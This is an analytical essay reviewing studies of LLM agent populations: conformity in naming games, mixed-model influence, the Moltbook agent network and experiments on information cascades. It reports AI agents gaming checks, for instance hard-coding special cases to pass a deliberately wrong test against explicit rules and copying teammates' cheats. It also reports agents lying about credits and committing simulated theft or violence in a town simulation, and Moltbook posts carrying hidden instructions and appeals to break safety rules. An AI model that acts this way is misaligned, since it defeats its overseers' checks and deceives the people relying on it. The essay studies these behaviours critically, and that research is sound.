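For β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, the tipping point is 0.284 when the group starts on A, the option it leans towards, and 0.109 when it starts on B. For 50 ordinary agents, this means that 15 unyielding agents can push the group off its preferred option and 6 can bring it back. The naming game had the same asymmetry in all three Llama models, where overturning M took more agents than overturning Q even though neither letter was a clear favourite at the start. (Claude had no such asymmetry, in keeping with its weaker bias.)

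The measured tipping points agreed fairly well with these predictions, and in some cases fewer than 10% unyielding agents were enough to tip the group. The team measured them by changing the number of unyielding agents in small steps, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back again. Groups tended to switch later than they would have if only the current numbers mattered. Part of this delay could be slow updating, because the program allowed only 50 updates between steps, about one per ordinary agent. It picked agents at random, so about a third of them would have had no turn. The group that stayed switched after the 35 agents left is better evidence of a lasting state.

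### What "misaligned" and "alone" mean in these experiments

De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from a balanced start, so a group of agents that lean towards cats is misaligned if it ends up supporting dogs. They also warn of populations that deviate from human values, but their experiment did not compare any choice with human values. If a model leaned towards the worse of two options, a group that settled on the better one would count as misaligned.

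The measure of what an agent would do alone is also indirect. *h* comes from the same fitted curve as β, so it describes how an agent chooses when it sees an evenly split group. An agent that sees nobody else's opinion might choose differently. The empty-memory test in the naming game comes closer to measuring solo behaviour, but the agent still learns from the prompt that it has a partner.

Replying to a list is also an unusual way to form an opinion. The agents read no arguments and gave no reasons, and the team turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum for the two commercial models. Language models are good at continuing patterns such as a page of lines that nearly all end in the same word, so some of the apparent conformity may be pattern completion. The team tried five introductions to the list, and the tanh curve fitted all of them, but every version kept the list. The wording also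 changed β and *h* enough that some pairs could be above the limit with one introduction and below it with another. The 60% figure therefore describes Gemma with a particular prompt.

In both studies, all agents in a group ran on the same model, and any agent could influence any other. Any two agents could meet in the naming game, and each agent in the opinion study saw everyone's choice. An agent on Moltbook, by contrast, reads a small, ranked selection of posts. Researchers have begun to study more restricted contact. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) checks 2,000 choices for any initial preference among the letters, then describes a naming game on fixed networks where each of 16 agents has three neighbours. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses stored response probabilities instead of live models to follow much larger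 groups for up to 100,000 rounds. For some pairs of words, the groups in that study never reach agreement, so full consensus may partly depend on the small, well-mixed groups used in the earlier experiments.

### Groups that mix models

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put different models in the same group. The 24 agents played a naming game with three meaningless five-letter labels, and each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard. The prompt did not mention a reward or a goal of agreement. In a typical group, a third of the agents ran on Claude Opus 5, a third on Sonnet 5 and a third on Haiku 4.5. Each model had its own label, which was the only one in its agents' memory at the start.

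The groups still converged, so they did not need the points from the earlier game to reach agreement. In all seven model families, the label of the largest or most capable model won most often. With only two models from a family, the stronger model's label won 67% of runs for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude and 83% for Qwen 3.5. When three models of similar size from different families shared a group, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, which is not clearly different from chance.

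Minegishi and colleagues explain this by giving each model a strength *w*, which measures how far it exaggerates the majority in its own memory. At *w* = 0, an agent uses each label as often as it has heard it. At higher values, it uses the commonest label more often than that, so its speech stays consistent while others waver. If *x*ₖ is label *k*'s share of the group's output and *w*ₖ is the strength of the model that introduced it, the share changes at the rate

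*x*ₖ(*w*ₖ*x*ₖ − *S*), where *S* is the sum of *wx*² over all labels

For the three Gemma 4 models, the fitted strengths are 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. When each label has a third of the output, *S* is 1.02. The largest model's label then grows at 13% per unit of time and the middle one's at 5%, while the smallest one's shrinks at 18%. A unit is roughly the time it takes to replace an agent's whole memory. The leading label then gains even faster, because its growth rate depends partly on its own share.

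In the Gemma groups, the largest model's label won 78% of the runs. In all three families for which the team fitted strengths, the order of the strengths matches the order of wins, but the team fitted them to the same runs, which weakens this evidence.

The experiment partly supports both sides. Every agent started with a record that favoured its own label, and by the end of a typical run about two-thirds of the agents had given up their labels because of what the others said. But the models' sizes, which were set before the group formed, largely predicted which model did most of the persuading.

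### An unsupervised town

*Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026), a news story of 21 November 2026, reported that Claude agents committed no crimes in a simulated world by themselves but committed some in a world they shared with other models. The underlying research, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI, describes a simulated town with more than 40 locations, where ten agents with long-term memories and over 120 tools lived for 15 days. The agents had to maintain their energy to survive and could pass new rules by a 70% vote. Their prompt prohibited theft, violence and arson, but they had working tools for all three.

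Four worlds each ran on a different model, and a fifth used all four models. The table shows the share of each model's actions that broke these rules.

| Model | In a world of its own | In the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |

In the mixed world, the two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, and one agent was responsible for all three. Yetman's story is accurate but leaves out these numbers, so a reader could easily think Claude committed far more crimes than it did.

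Akkil and colleagues call the effect "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. In their data on lying, however, Claude agents showed the opposite pattern. In the Claude-only world, the team confirmed 18 cases in which an agent falsely told others that it had run out of credits. In the mixed world, it confirmed 12 deceptions of all kinds, none by a Claude agent.

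Grok's tenfold fall is the largest change and the most likely to be an effect of interacting with other models. However, all the agents in the Grok-only world died within four days, so its rate covers only a short, desperate period, while the mixed world lasted 15 days. Gemini's small fall is hard to interpret because its three agents in the mixed world differed widely, with rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. Two of them committed 91% of all the violations in that world.

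The team ran each world several times and found broadly the same outcomes, but the figures come from one run of each. The paper makes no causal claims about the models. Its main advantage over the naming game is realism, since agents had memories, tools and something to lose. Most of its evidence favours the sceptics, because Gemini broke the most rules in both kinds of world and Claude broke the fewest.

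### A result that would settle the point

Laboratory studies have shown that interaction can change what agents choose when the choice is a single word. Groups of the same model, given the same prompt, can settle on opposite choices, and sometimes a group settles on a choice its members would not reach from a neutral start. Testing whether this also happens in longer work with tools would require an experiment as controlled as the opinion study and as realistic as the simulated town.

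Such an experiment could use a task with two workable methods, such as a safer and a quicker way for a team to store its passwords. The researchers would first give each model the task many times with no trace of other agents. They would then run many mixed groups whose agents have memory and a limited view of each other, randomly assigning a starting method to a few agents in each group. If the groups' final methods follow the random assignment, even when it favours a method that nearly every agent rejects alone, interaction changes what agents do. If nearly all groups return to the solo choice, as they did on renewable energy, the interaction view fails for that task.

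Another set of lone agents could read the messages from one of these groups without being able to reply. If they changed their methods as much as the group's members did, reading the majority's messages would be enough to explain each agent's choice, and the group would matter only as the source of those messages.

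## Whether social feedback changes the agents or only what gets seen

The laboratory groups settled on shared choices by reading one another's messages. Moltbook's agents also receive votes. In the weaker version of the engagement view, votes only affect which posts agents read, while in the stronger version they also change the agents that receive them. Two studies of Moltbook tested the stronger version, and their results seem to contradict each other.

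*MoltNet*, which covers the site's first month, finds that agents post more after a popular post and drift from their personas, and concludes that they "respond strongly to social rewards". *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) finds that votes have almost no influence on what agents write later. The studies measured different things, and only the second compared the effect of votes with chance.

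### The output shift ratio

For each agent, *MoltNet* finds the post with the most votes and calculates the output shift ratio:

*r* = (posts written after the most upvoted post) / (all the agent's posts)

The study treats an *r* above 0.5 as a sign that the agent became more active after its greatest success. It ranks about 45,000 agents by karma and takes a moving average of *r* along the ranking. The average falls from about 0.6 for the agents with the most karma to about 0.35 for those with a karma of 5. Below that, agents have so few posts that *r* fluctuates widely.

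An agent can have a high ratio without having responded to anything. Suppose an agent writes one post a day for ten days, whatever happens, and its first post draws the most votes. Nine of its ten posts come afterwards, so *r* is 0.9. If the tenth post had drawn the most votes, *r* would be 0, even though the agent behaved identically.

The study doesn't give the ratio expected by chance, but it can be calculated. If votes fell at random, the most upvoted of *n* posts would be equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, and the average ratio would be (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). This is 33% for agents with three posts, 45% for ten and 49.5% for a hundred. Karma adds up over an agent's posts, so agents with more karma have usually written more. The ratio would therefore be lower further down the ranking even if no agent noticed a vote, and 35% is about the ratio expected by chance for agents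 with three or four posts.

Chance alone cannot explain the 60% at the top, because the formula never gives more than 50%, but the timing of the posts might. Messages that mint or trade tokens under a scheme called mbc-20 make up 57.2% of all posts in the data, and agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. If an agent wrote four ordinary posts in its first week and six minting messages on 9 February, and one of the ordinary posts was its most popular, its ratio would be at least 0.6.

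The minting messages could also explain some of the drift in content, because token code does not resemble any agent's profile. *MoltNet* measured how closely posts resemble the agent's profile, for 9,214 agents with a usable profile and at least three posts. Average similarity fell from 0.345 before the agent's most upvoted post to 0.256 after it, and 71% of agents moved away from their profiles. Many agents also begin by introducing themselves in posts that are unusually close to their profiles, so their later posts would be less similar even if nobody had voted.

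The study's data show such a decline over time. Among agents active for at least seven days, the running average similarity of posts and comments to the agent's profile fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. This measure did not take votes into account. When the researchers matched texts with the profiles of randomly chosen agents, the median similarity was 0.491, so even at the start the agents' texts matched their own profiles barely better than random ones. Votes may still have contributed, because similarity fell more around the most upvoted post than over the week. But a running average responds slowly to change, so the weekly figures may understate the decline.

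### Net Progress

Li and colleagues ask a narrower question: after some of an agent's posts do well and others do badly, do its next posts become more like the successful ones? They represent each post by an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The test then has four steps:

1. Take ten consecutive posts by one agent, and the ten that follow.
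2. Among the first ten, find the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, where a score is upvotes minus downvotes.
3. Average the embeddings of the high-scoring posts, the low-scoring posts, the current ten and the next ten.
4. Calculate how far the agent has moved from its low-scoring posts and towards its high-scoring ones.

With *d* as the distance between two averages (one minus their cosine similarity), the result is

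Net Progress = [*d*(next, low) − *d*(current, low)] − [*d*(next, high) − *d*(current, high)]

Suppose an agent's current posts are at a distance of 0.20 from both the high-scoring and the low-scoring posts. If its next ten are 0.15 from the high-scoring posts and 0.26 from the low-scoring ones, Net Progress is 0.06 − (−0.05) = 0.11, and the agent has moved towards what its readers liked. If the agent instead takes up an entirely new subject and both distances rise to 0.50, Net Progress is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.

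Li and colleagues compare the result with chance using a permutation baseline, in which they shuffle the scores among the ten current posts and repeat the calculation. Shuffling removes the link between scores and texts but keeps the texts and their order, so any slow change in an agent's subject appears in both versions. The real and shuffled values both centre on zero and almost coincide, whereas the real values would tend to be higher if agents learned from votes. The same is true when the researchers compare wording instead of meaning.

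This is good evidence against learning from votes, partly because the test would detect even mistaken learning. An agent that imitated its own most popular posts would have positive Net Progress even if those posts had been popular by luck.

However, the test covers only agents with at least 20 posts, while the average in *MoltNet* is seven. Li and colleagues also found that the busiest agents change least over time, so the test may have covered the agents least likely to respond. Many posts have no votes, which makes the split between high and low scores partly arbitrary. If eight of an agent's ten posts have no votes, one of its three "high-scoring" posts and all three "low-scoring" posts are arbitrary picks from the ties. The study also dates from mid-February, before Moltbook's routine told agents to look at activity on their own posts, so many agents may have ignored their scores because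 they never fetched them.

### Whether both results can hold

The two results are compatible because one concerns how much agents write and the other what they write. An agent might divide its posts evenly between software and philosophy and receive votes only for philosophy. If it then posts twice as often in the same proportions, its output has risen but its Net Progress is zero. The drift from personas is also compatible with zero Net Progress, because an agent that turns to minting tokens moves away from its profile but also moves about equally far from its popular and unpopular posts.

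The two findings are compatible, but one or both could still be wrong. The finding about content held up in a comparison with chance, at least for busy agents in the site's first weeks, but the finding about quantity has not yet been tested that way. A first step would be to shuffle each agent's votes among its posts and recalculate *r*, as Li and colleagues did for content. That would correct for the number of posts but not for timing, because posts from the busy early days probably had more potential voters. A better comparison would match each agent that had a popular post with one that joined on the same day and posted as often but had none, and then count what both wrote over the following week.

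### Three places where engagement could select

If votes don't teach agents anything, they could still change what the site produces by affecting what survives. This could happen in three places.

| Place | What engagement would keep or copy | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The feed | Posts that other agents read and imitate | Posts with some trait get more votes, and agents who read them write more posts with that trait |
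| The owners | Agents that people keep running or copy | Owners shut down or rewrite agents because of low scores |
| Training | Text that shapes later models | Models trained on popular posts differ from models trained on other posts from the same site |

### Which posts agents see

Selection in the feed is the first term of the Price equation, and it occurs only if votes correlate with some trait of the posts. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers the site's first nine days, when 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts. It describes an "illusion of sociality", in which agents talk like a community but rarely converse, with only 4.1% of the links between agents running both ways.

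Zhang and colleagues used a pattern-matching program to flag posts containing attacks, such as hidden instructions, attempts to steal data and appeals to agents to break free of their safety rules. Flagged posts had an average score of 309.3 and 8.0 comments, compared with 51.3 and 3.8 for other posts. They conclude that the ranking system amplifies adversarial content.

One or two posts could account for the sixfold difference in scores. The paper's other averages imply a mean score of about 62 for all posts, and therefore roughly 5,600 flagged posts with 1.7 million points in total. Two posts on the site had more than 730,000 points each. If the program flagged both, the remaining flagged posts averaged about 49 points, slightly less than ordinary posts. Zhang and colleagues classify the site's four highest-scoring posts as attacks, but those four had 2.77 million points in total, so the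 reported average cannot include them all.

The highest scores were probably not genuine either. A score of 730,000 is 27 times the number of agents in the data. A post from the same period, "The Scoreboard is Fake", described a flaw in the voting system and included code that sent 50 votes at once. In the later and much larger collection by Zerhoudi and colleagues, no post has more than 7,858 upvotes, which suggests Moltbook removed the false votes or the posts. One of the four posts came from EnronEnjoyer, an account that also took part in the comment flood of 5 February. False votes may have distorted the karma ranking in *MoltNet* as well, since its top agent has 14.6 million points, more than three times the total upvotes Zerhoudi and colleagues counted.

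The twofold difference in comments is more credible, although "The Scoreboard is Fake", with 9,941 comments, alone adds about 1.8 to the average of 8.0. Comments also don't imply approval. Zhang and colleagues found that 7.5% of responses to attacks were warnings or reports, 4.9% complied with the attack, and 17% discussed it as philosophy.

They also found that the length of a post did not predict its score (correlation 0.000) and concluded that effort brings no reward. But a handful of posts with more than half a million points dominate this correlation too, so it mostly reflects whether those posts were long. A rank correlation would be more informative. Length is also a poor measure of effort for a language model, which can write a long post as easily as a short one.

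Even if votes follow a trait, they select for it only to the extent that they change what agents read. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, cite a finding that 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. A feed that shows popular posts to more agents could produce this concentration, but so could false votes. The timing of comments suggests that much of the attention on Moltbook doesn't depend on votes. Zhang and colleagues found that the median time to a post's first comment was 16 seconds, and that 90.3% of first comments arrived within a minute. Few agents could have voted by then, so these commenters were probably reading the newest posts. De Marzo and colleagues found that a ten-hour-old post receives new comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, so votes have little time to help a post.

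The last requirement is that agents write differently because of what they have read. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied agents that left messages for each other on a public wiki. The agents chose pages roughly in proportion to each page's share of the list of recent edits, and they tended to copy the wording already on the page. The number of agents that had already written on a page made much less difference.

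Li and colleagues seem to find the opposite on Moltbook. They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day. The wiki agents copied wording from the page they were adding to, so both findings could hold if reading affects the message an agent is writing at that moment but has little effect on what it writes days later.

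If so, votes can influence a group without changing any of its members, by affecting which messages an agent sees just before it writes. There is good evidence that visible text shapes what agents write, but only weak evidence that Moltbook's votes favour any particular kind of post.

### Which agents owners keep running

Moltbook can't shut down an unpopular agent, but the agent's owner can. Most accounts disappear quickly. Across the 15,082 accounts studied in *Let There Be Claws* (2026), the median time between first and last recorded actions was 2.48 minutes, and only 13.1% of accounts lasted 72 hours. With losses on this scale, even a slight preference among owners for keeping popular agents could change the population.

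Nobody has shown such a preference. The strongest pattern in *Let There Be Claws* is that an account's lifespan depended on when it joined, averaging 85 hours for the earliest group and 0.7 hours for the latest. Some of this difference arises because data collection ended, so an account that appeared twelve hours before the end could not have a recorded lifespan of more than twelve hours.

Comparing the karma of surviving and vanished agents would not show whether karma affects survival either. An agent that collects two votes a day has 60 after a month, while an equally popular agent whose owner loses interest after a day has two. Karma would therefore correlate with survival even if no owner ever looked at it. A fair comparison would cover agents that joined at the same time and relate each one's first-day votes to whether it was still active a week later.

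If owners did respond to votes by rewriting their agents, the effect could be large. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen of their own agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Four of them differed from a standard agent only in their personality file, SOUL.md. An agent told to speak rarely but with certainty averaged 9.3 words per message, and one told to explain things averaged 261.5. Changing the underlying model instead produced averages between 92 and 216 words. Each condition had only one agent, but the gap between 9 and 261 words is too wide to be chance.

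Some owners could also select among their agents. Zhang and colleagues found 141 accounts with numbered versions of the same name. Someone who runs that many similar agents could easily keep the popular ones and drop the others. This is only a possibility for now, and the evidence for selection by owners is the weakest of the three.

### Which text trains later models

The filter in Clark's thought experiment would turn the whole site into a reinforcement learning environment, where a model practises and is rewarded for doing well. He also asked what would happen when models trained this way joined Moltbook. Their posts would become material for the next round of filtering and training.

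Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, tested a simpler case without filtering for popularity. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on about 232,000 posts from the site's first twelve days, and trained other copies on the same number of Reddit samples for comparison. They then gave each copy TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The original model answered 36.6% correctly.

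| Training text | Light training | Medium training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | 23.1% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| Reddit | 20.9% | 21.3% | 21.4% |

Judging by the Reddit comparison, most of the fall from 36.6% to 18.7% appears to come from training on social media posts of any kind, rather than on text by AI agents in particular. Brach and colleagues also had another model rate how well the copies' answers agreed with human values, on a scale of up to 100. The original model scored 93.1, and the Moltbook copies scored 90.6, 80.0 and 92.5 as training increased, which is not the consistent decline the paper describes. The lowest score has a wide margin of error, and the matching Reddit copy did worse, with 75.0.

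The experiment shows that training on text from the site can change a model, but it used only one model and one test of truthfulness. It doesn't show whether engagement selects anything, because the training data included both popular and ignored posts. To find out, researchers could train one copy of the model on the highest-scoring posts and another on the same number of posts drawn at random from the same days and communities. Any difference between the copies would come from the choice of posts.

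Whoever builds the filter Clark imagines would have to decide what counts as rich discussion. A filter based on scores would have admitted the posts with 700,000 dubious votes, and one based on comments would have favoured threads flooded by spam bots. Text could therefore reach later models because somebody had manipulated the counts, even if no agent liked it.

### A randomised vote experiment

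To find out whether votes change agents or only what agents see, researchers could give out votes at random. They would need their own agents and a private copy of the site, since false votes on Moltbook would mislead everyone else there. All the agents would run on the same underlying model and, as in the study by Wilson and colleagues, follow the same routine. The researchers would assign each agent at random to one of four groups:

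| Group | Author sees extra votes on its posts | Feed ranks posts as if they had extra votes |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | No |
| Feedback only | Yes | No |
| Visibility only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

In the last three groups, a random half of each agent's posts would get the extra votes. A post that ranks higher may also attract real votes and replies, so the site would have to hide these from authors in the visibility-only group, who would otherwise receive feedback.

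The researchers would count posts per week to see whether feedback makes agents write more. To test for a change in content, they would calculate Net Progress with the random votes as the scores. Early introductions, busy days and bursts of token minting could not bias either result, because they would affect all the groups equally on average. The researchers would also check whether other agents' posts came to resemble those the feed had promoted.

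If the stronger version of the engagement view is right, agents in the feedback-only group will write more than those in the control group, or their posts will become more like the ones that were rewarded. If only the weaker version is right, those two groups will behave alike, but other agents will imitate promoted posts. If behaviour comes entirely from training and instructions, neither kind of extra vote will affect it. The researchers could also compare how much sensational and plain posts gain from promotion. If they gain equally, votes merely amplify luck, as in the urn model. If sensational posts gain more, the feed selects for sensation.

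The experiment would not have to be large. If agents write ten posts a week on average, with a standard deviation of five, detecting a rise to twelve with the usual 80% chance of success would take about 100 agents who see extra votes and 100 who don't. However, agents on the same site influence each other, so the researchers should divide them among several separate copies of the site, which would probably require more agents.

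Researchers need to control the agents' instructions as carefully as the votes. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated a site like the Chinese network Weibo and found that agents' sensitivity to counts of likes and reshares depended on the context. They also warn that even a default prompt may influence how agents behave, so it isn't a neutral control. Researchers should therefore run the experiment twice, once with a routine that tells agents to check their scores and once with a routine that never mentions them. If votes change agents only under the first routine, the instruction to check scores is part of the cause.

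A similar trial could test selection by owners. Volunteers would each run an agent and see a score that the researchers had raised or lowered at random. After a month, the researchers would count how many volunteers in each group had stopped their agent or rewritten its personality file.

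## Whether adding checks or selection brings back the intended behaviour

Adding selection or checks to a group of agents may not bring back the behaviour its designers wanted. Theory partly supports the idea that groups go astray because they lack selection and checks, since a group without checks can settle on a wrong answer even when every member reasons well. But in recent experiments, agents that had to pass a flawed test copied each other's ways of cheating it, and models trained on what an audience preferred often became less truthful.

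### How a group without checks settles on a wrong answer

In an information cascade, each member ignores what it knows itself because it has better reason to follow earlier choices. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, explain this with a classroom experiment. An urn is equally likely to hold two blue balls and one yellow or two yellow and one blue. Students take turns to draw a ball, put it back without showing anyone, and announce which colour they think is in the majority. A draw shows the majority colour two times in three. A student whose evidence is evenly balanced announces the colour she drew.

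- The first student has only her own draw, so she announces that colour.
- The second student knows what the first one drew. If his ball is the same colour, he announces it. If it is different, his evidence is balanced and he still announces his own.
- If the first two announcements agree, the third student follows them whatever she draws, because her ball is one piece of evidence against two. Her announcement therefore tells the fourth student nothing new, and everyone after her also follows.
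- If the first two announcements differ, they cancel out, and the third student is in the same position as the first.

The chance that the first two students both draw the wrong colour is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The chance that both draw the right one is 4/9, and in the remaining cases the process starts again. The group therefore ends up on the wrong colour with probability (1/9)/(1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5.

One group in five is wrong, and adding more students doesn't help. On average, only 3.6 students announce a colour before the cascade starts, and later draws have no influence. If 101 students showed each other their draws and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. Every student reasons correctly. A late student who follows the others is right 80% of the time instead of 67%, but the group loses her evidence.

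The error rate depends on how students break ties. In the version that Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) describe in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a student with balanced evidence tosses a coin. If each draw is right with probability *p*, the group ends up on the right answer with probability

*p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

For *p* = 2/3 this is 5/7, so two groups in seven are wrong. The error rate is higher because the second student may have drawn the other colour and matched the first announcement only after a coin toss, so two matching announcements are now weaker evidence.

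A cascade rests on little evidence, so a little more can break it. Peres and colleagues show that a group eventually learns the right answer if some students ignore the others and announce their own draw, even if nobody knows which students these are. The best long-run policy is for student *t* to ignore the others with a probability proportional to 1/*t*. For this urn, their formula gives about 35/*t*, so the first 35 students would all announce their own draws, and the thousandth would do so 3.5% of the time. In a long line, the error rate falls to about 11.6/*t*, or 1.2% for the thousandth student. Nearly all the remaining errors come from students who ignored the others and drew the wrong colour.

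Opening the urn would be a perfect correctness check, but a weak check can make the group less accurate. Suppose the teacher begins by announcing the result of a test that is right 70% of the time. This is better evidence than a single draw, so the first student follows it whatever she draws, and so does everyone else. The group is then right 70% of the time, down from 80% without the test. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the general effect, in which better public information leads people to stop using their own evidence sooner.

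They also show that a group can stay with an inferior option even when everyone sees the results. In their example, one option pays either 1 or −1 and another pays either 2 or −2. If the first turns out to pay 1, the group may stay with it forever and never learn that the second would have paid 2, because a check can only test options that somebody has tried.

### Cascades among language-model agents

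In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested whether cascades of language-model agents correct themselves. They adapted the Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets. In the new version, each agent saw 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some markets, agents also saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Other agents chose without this information, so the researchers could measure each song's own appeal.

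In the human experiment, later choices matched the songs' own appeal better than earlier ones in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the 13 language models, the match improved for some and worsened for others, and the average change was close to zero when the list put the most recommended songs first. Models that scored higher on a general capability index strayed less from their independent judgements, and GPT-5 strayed about as far as people did in this ranked version. Agents were less influenced when they could read 12 songs instead of four, which fits the idea that cascades form because members have too little evidence of their own.

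The comparison with people is loose because the people listened to recordings and could sample as many songs as they liked. Displaying the counts may also matter. *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated another herding experiment but replaced a summary of how many peers had chosen each answer with a round-table discussion. Herding fell considerably and, in some versions, disappeared. Moltbook displays its vote counts, so it is closer to the song experiment in that respect.

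Groups of agents may also have less independent evidence to lose than the students do. The students' draws are independent, but agents running the same model on the same prompt are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Pooling their judgements would then help less, and an outside check would be more valuable.

### Cooperative problem-solving on Moltbook

Moltbook has no such outside check, and one study seems to show that its agents rarely solve problems together. In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) searched 60,045 technical threads from the site's first three weeks for signs of collaboration. A thread qualified if it had at least three agents, five comments and one technical keyword, and lasted at least half an hour. Only 164 threads qualified, and Yee and Koh count 11 of them (6.7%) as successes.

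Success here means a score of at least 0.5 on a scale they designed:

| Component | Weight | Average in the 11 successes | Average in the other 153 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thread contains code | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Comments are long and positive in tone | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| The code includes tests | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| The code is valid Python | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

No component of the score measures whether the agents solved the problem. A thread with valid code that does the wrong thing gets 0.50 without counting its comments, which is enough to count as a success. If the agents instead reach the right answer in plain words, their thread can get at most 0.30 and counts as a failure. The 6.7% is therefore closer to the share of discussions that produced code than to the share that solved the problem.

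Yee and Koh also compared the 164 threads with single-agent threads of similar length in the same communities. The collaborative threads scored 0.88 standard deviations lower, which they attribute to coordination overhead, though they warn that agents may have gathered around harder problems. Another possible reason is that an agent posting alone is more likely to be publishing finished code, and a group to be discussing something. The successful threads averaged 21 participants and the others 9.4. This could mean that larger groups work better, or only that somebody is more likely to post code when more agents take part.

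The finding that agents rarely collaborate is more reliable than the success rate. Fewer than 0.3% of technical threads met even these modest conditions, which fits the earlier evidence that Moltbook's agents seldom return to a conversation. To find out how often the agents were right, someone would have to run the code or have experts judge the answers.

### Agents that have to pass a flawed test

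Programming teams normally run their code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when the test itself is wrong. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents and six commercial models, although about four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

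Each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. For example, a task to add two numbers might include a test that requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. An agent could pass that test by adding a special rule for that case, but the instructions prohibited special rules and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed the test or report the test as faulty.

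In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. A program labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated under different conditions.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, with no mention of acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
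| No other agent's work, but a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| One accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, and a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat reviewed by another agent, which nearly always rejected it | 59 of 172 (34%) |
| A cheat with no label | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A cheat with no label, and a teammate's warning in the chat | 18 of 84 (21%) |

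The acceptance sentence had this effect even though these agents had not seen anyone cheat. The sentence only described how the check worked, and the rule against special cases still applied. This effect also explains why 33% of agents in another experiment cheated in the first round, when their team's record was still empty.

In later rounds of that experiment, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this difference could come from the problems, since agents on the same team may be likely to cheat on the same ones. Vaid controlled for this by planting records. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% without it. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose less, from 17% to 58%.

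### How a faulty check becomes a norm

Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. Some said so in their written reasoning, for example "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". The label meant only that the code's output had matched the expected answers in a test file, one line of which was wrong. Agents took the label as a sign of what the team allowed, so the mistake became a norm that overrode the written rule.

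The other explanation is that agents learn how to cheat from the record. This must account for much of the effect, because 64% of agents copied a cheat that had no label. In another experiment, removing the labels from the record reduced copying only from 81 to 74 of 84 agents, although the sentence about acceptance remained. Both explanations are probably right, in that agents learn the method from the record and the label makes them more willing to use it.

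Adding a check to a team with a shared record also adds selection among messages, even if nobody removes an agent or ranks the submissions. Agents copied accepted cheats more often than the same cheats labelled "rejected", so the check influenced what spread. In this experiment, the check favoured cheating because no honest program could pass. Honest failures may also have encouraged cheating. When agents saw six teammates whose honest code had failed, 14% cheated, compared with 2 of the 314 agents with an empty record in the same experiment.

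### Reviewers, warnings and differences between models

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. It ran on the same model as the workers, 34% of whom cheated after seeing the reviewed code. So workers cheated even though their model could recognise this kind of cheat when acting as a reviewer.

It is less clear that seeing a rejected cheat caused the workers to cheat, because the experiment had no comparison group of workers with an empty record. Seeing the rejected cheat increased cheating considerably if such workers would have cheated 6% of the time, but not at all if they would have cheated 44% of the time, as agents did after reading the acceptance sentence. Vaid's experiments with planted labels are better evidence that rejecting cheats is not enough to prevent cheating, because most agents copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected.

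Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating if they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after one teammate had cheated and nobody objected. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A message in the team chat had a large effect, while a note above an honest agent's code in the record had almost none.

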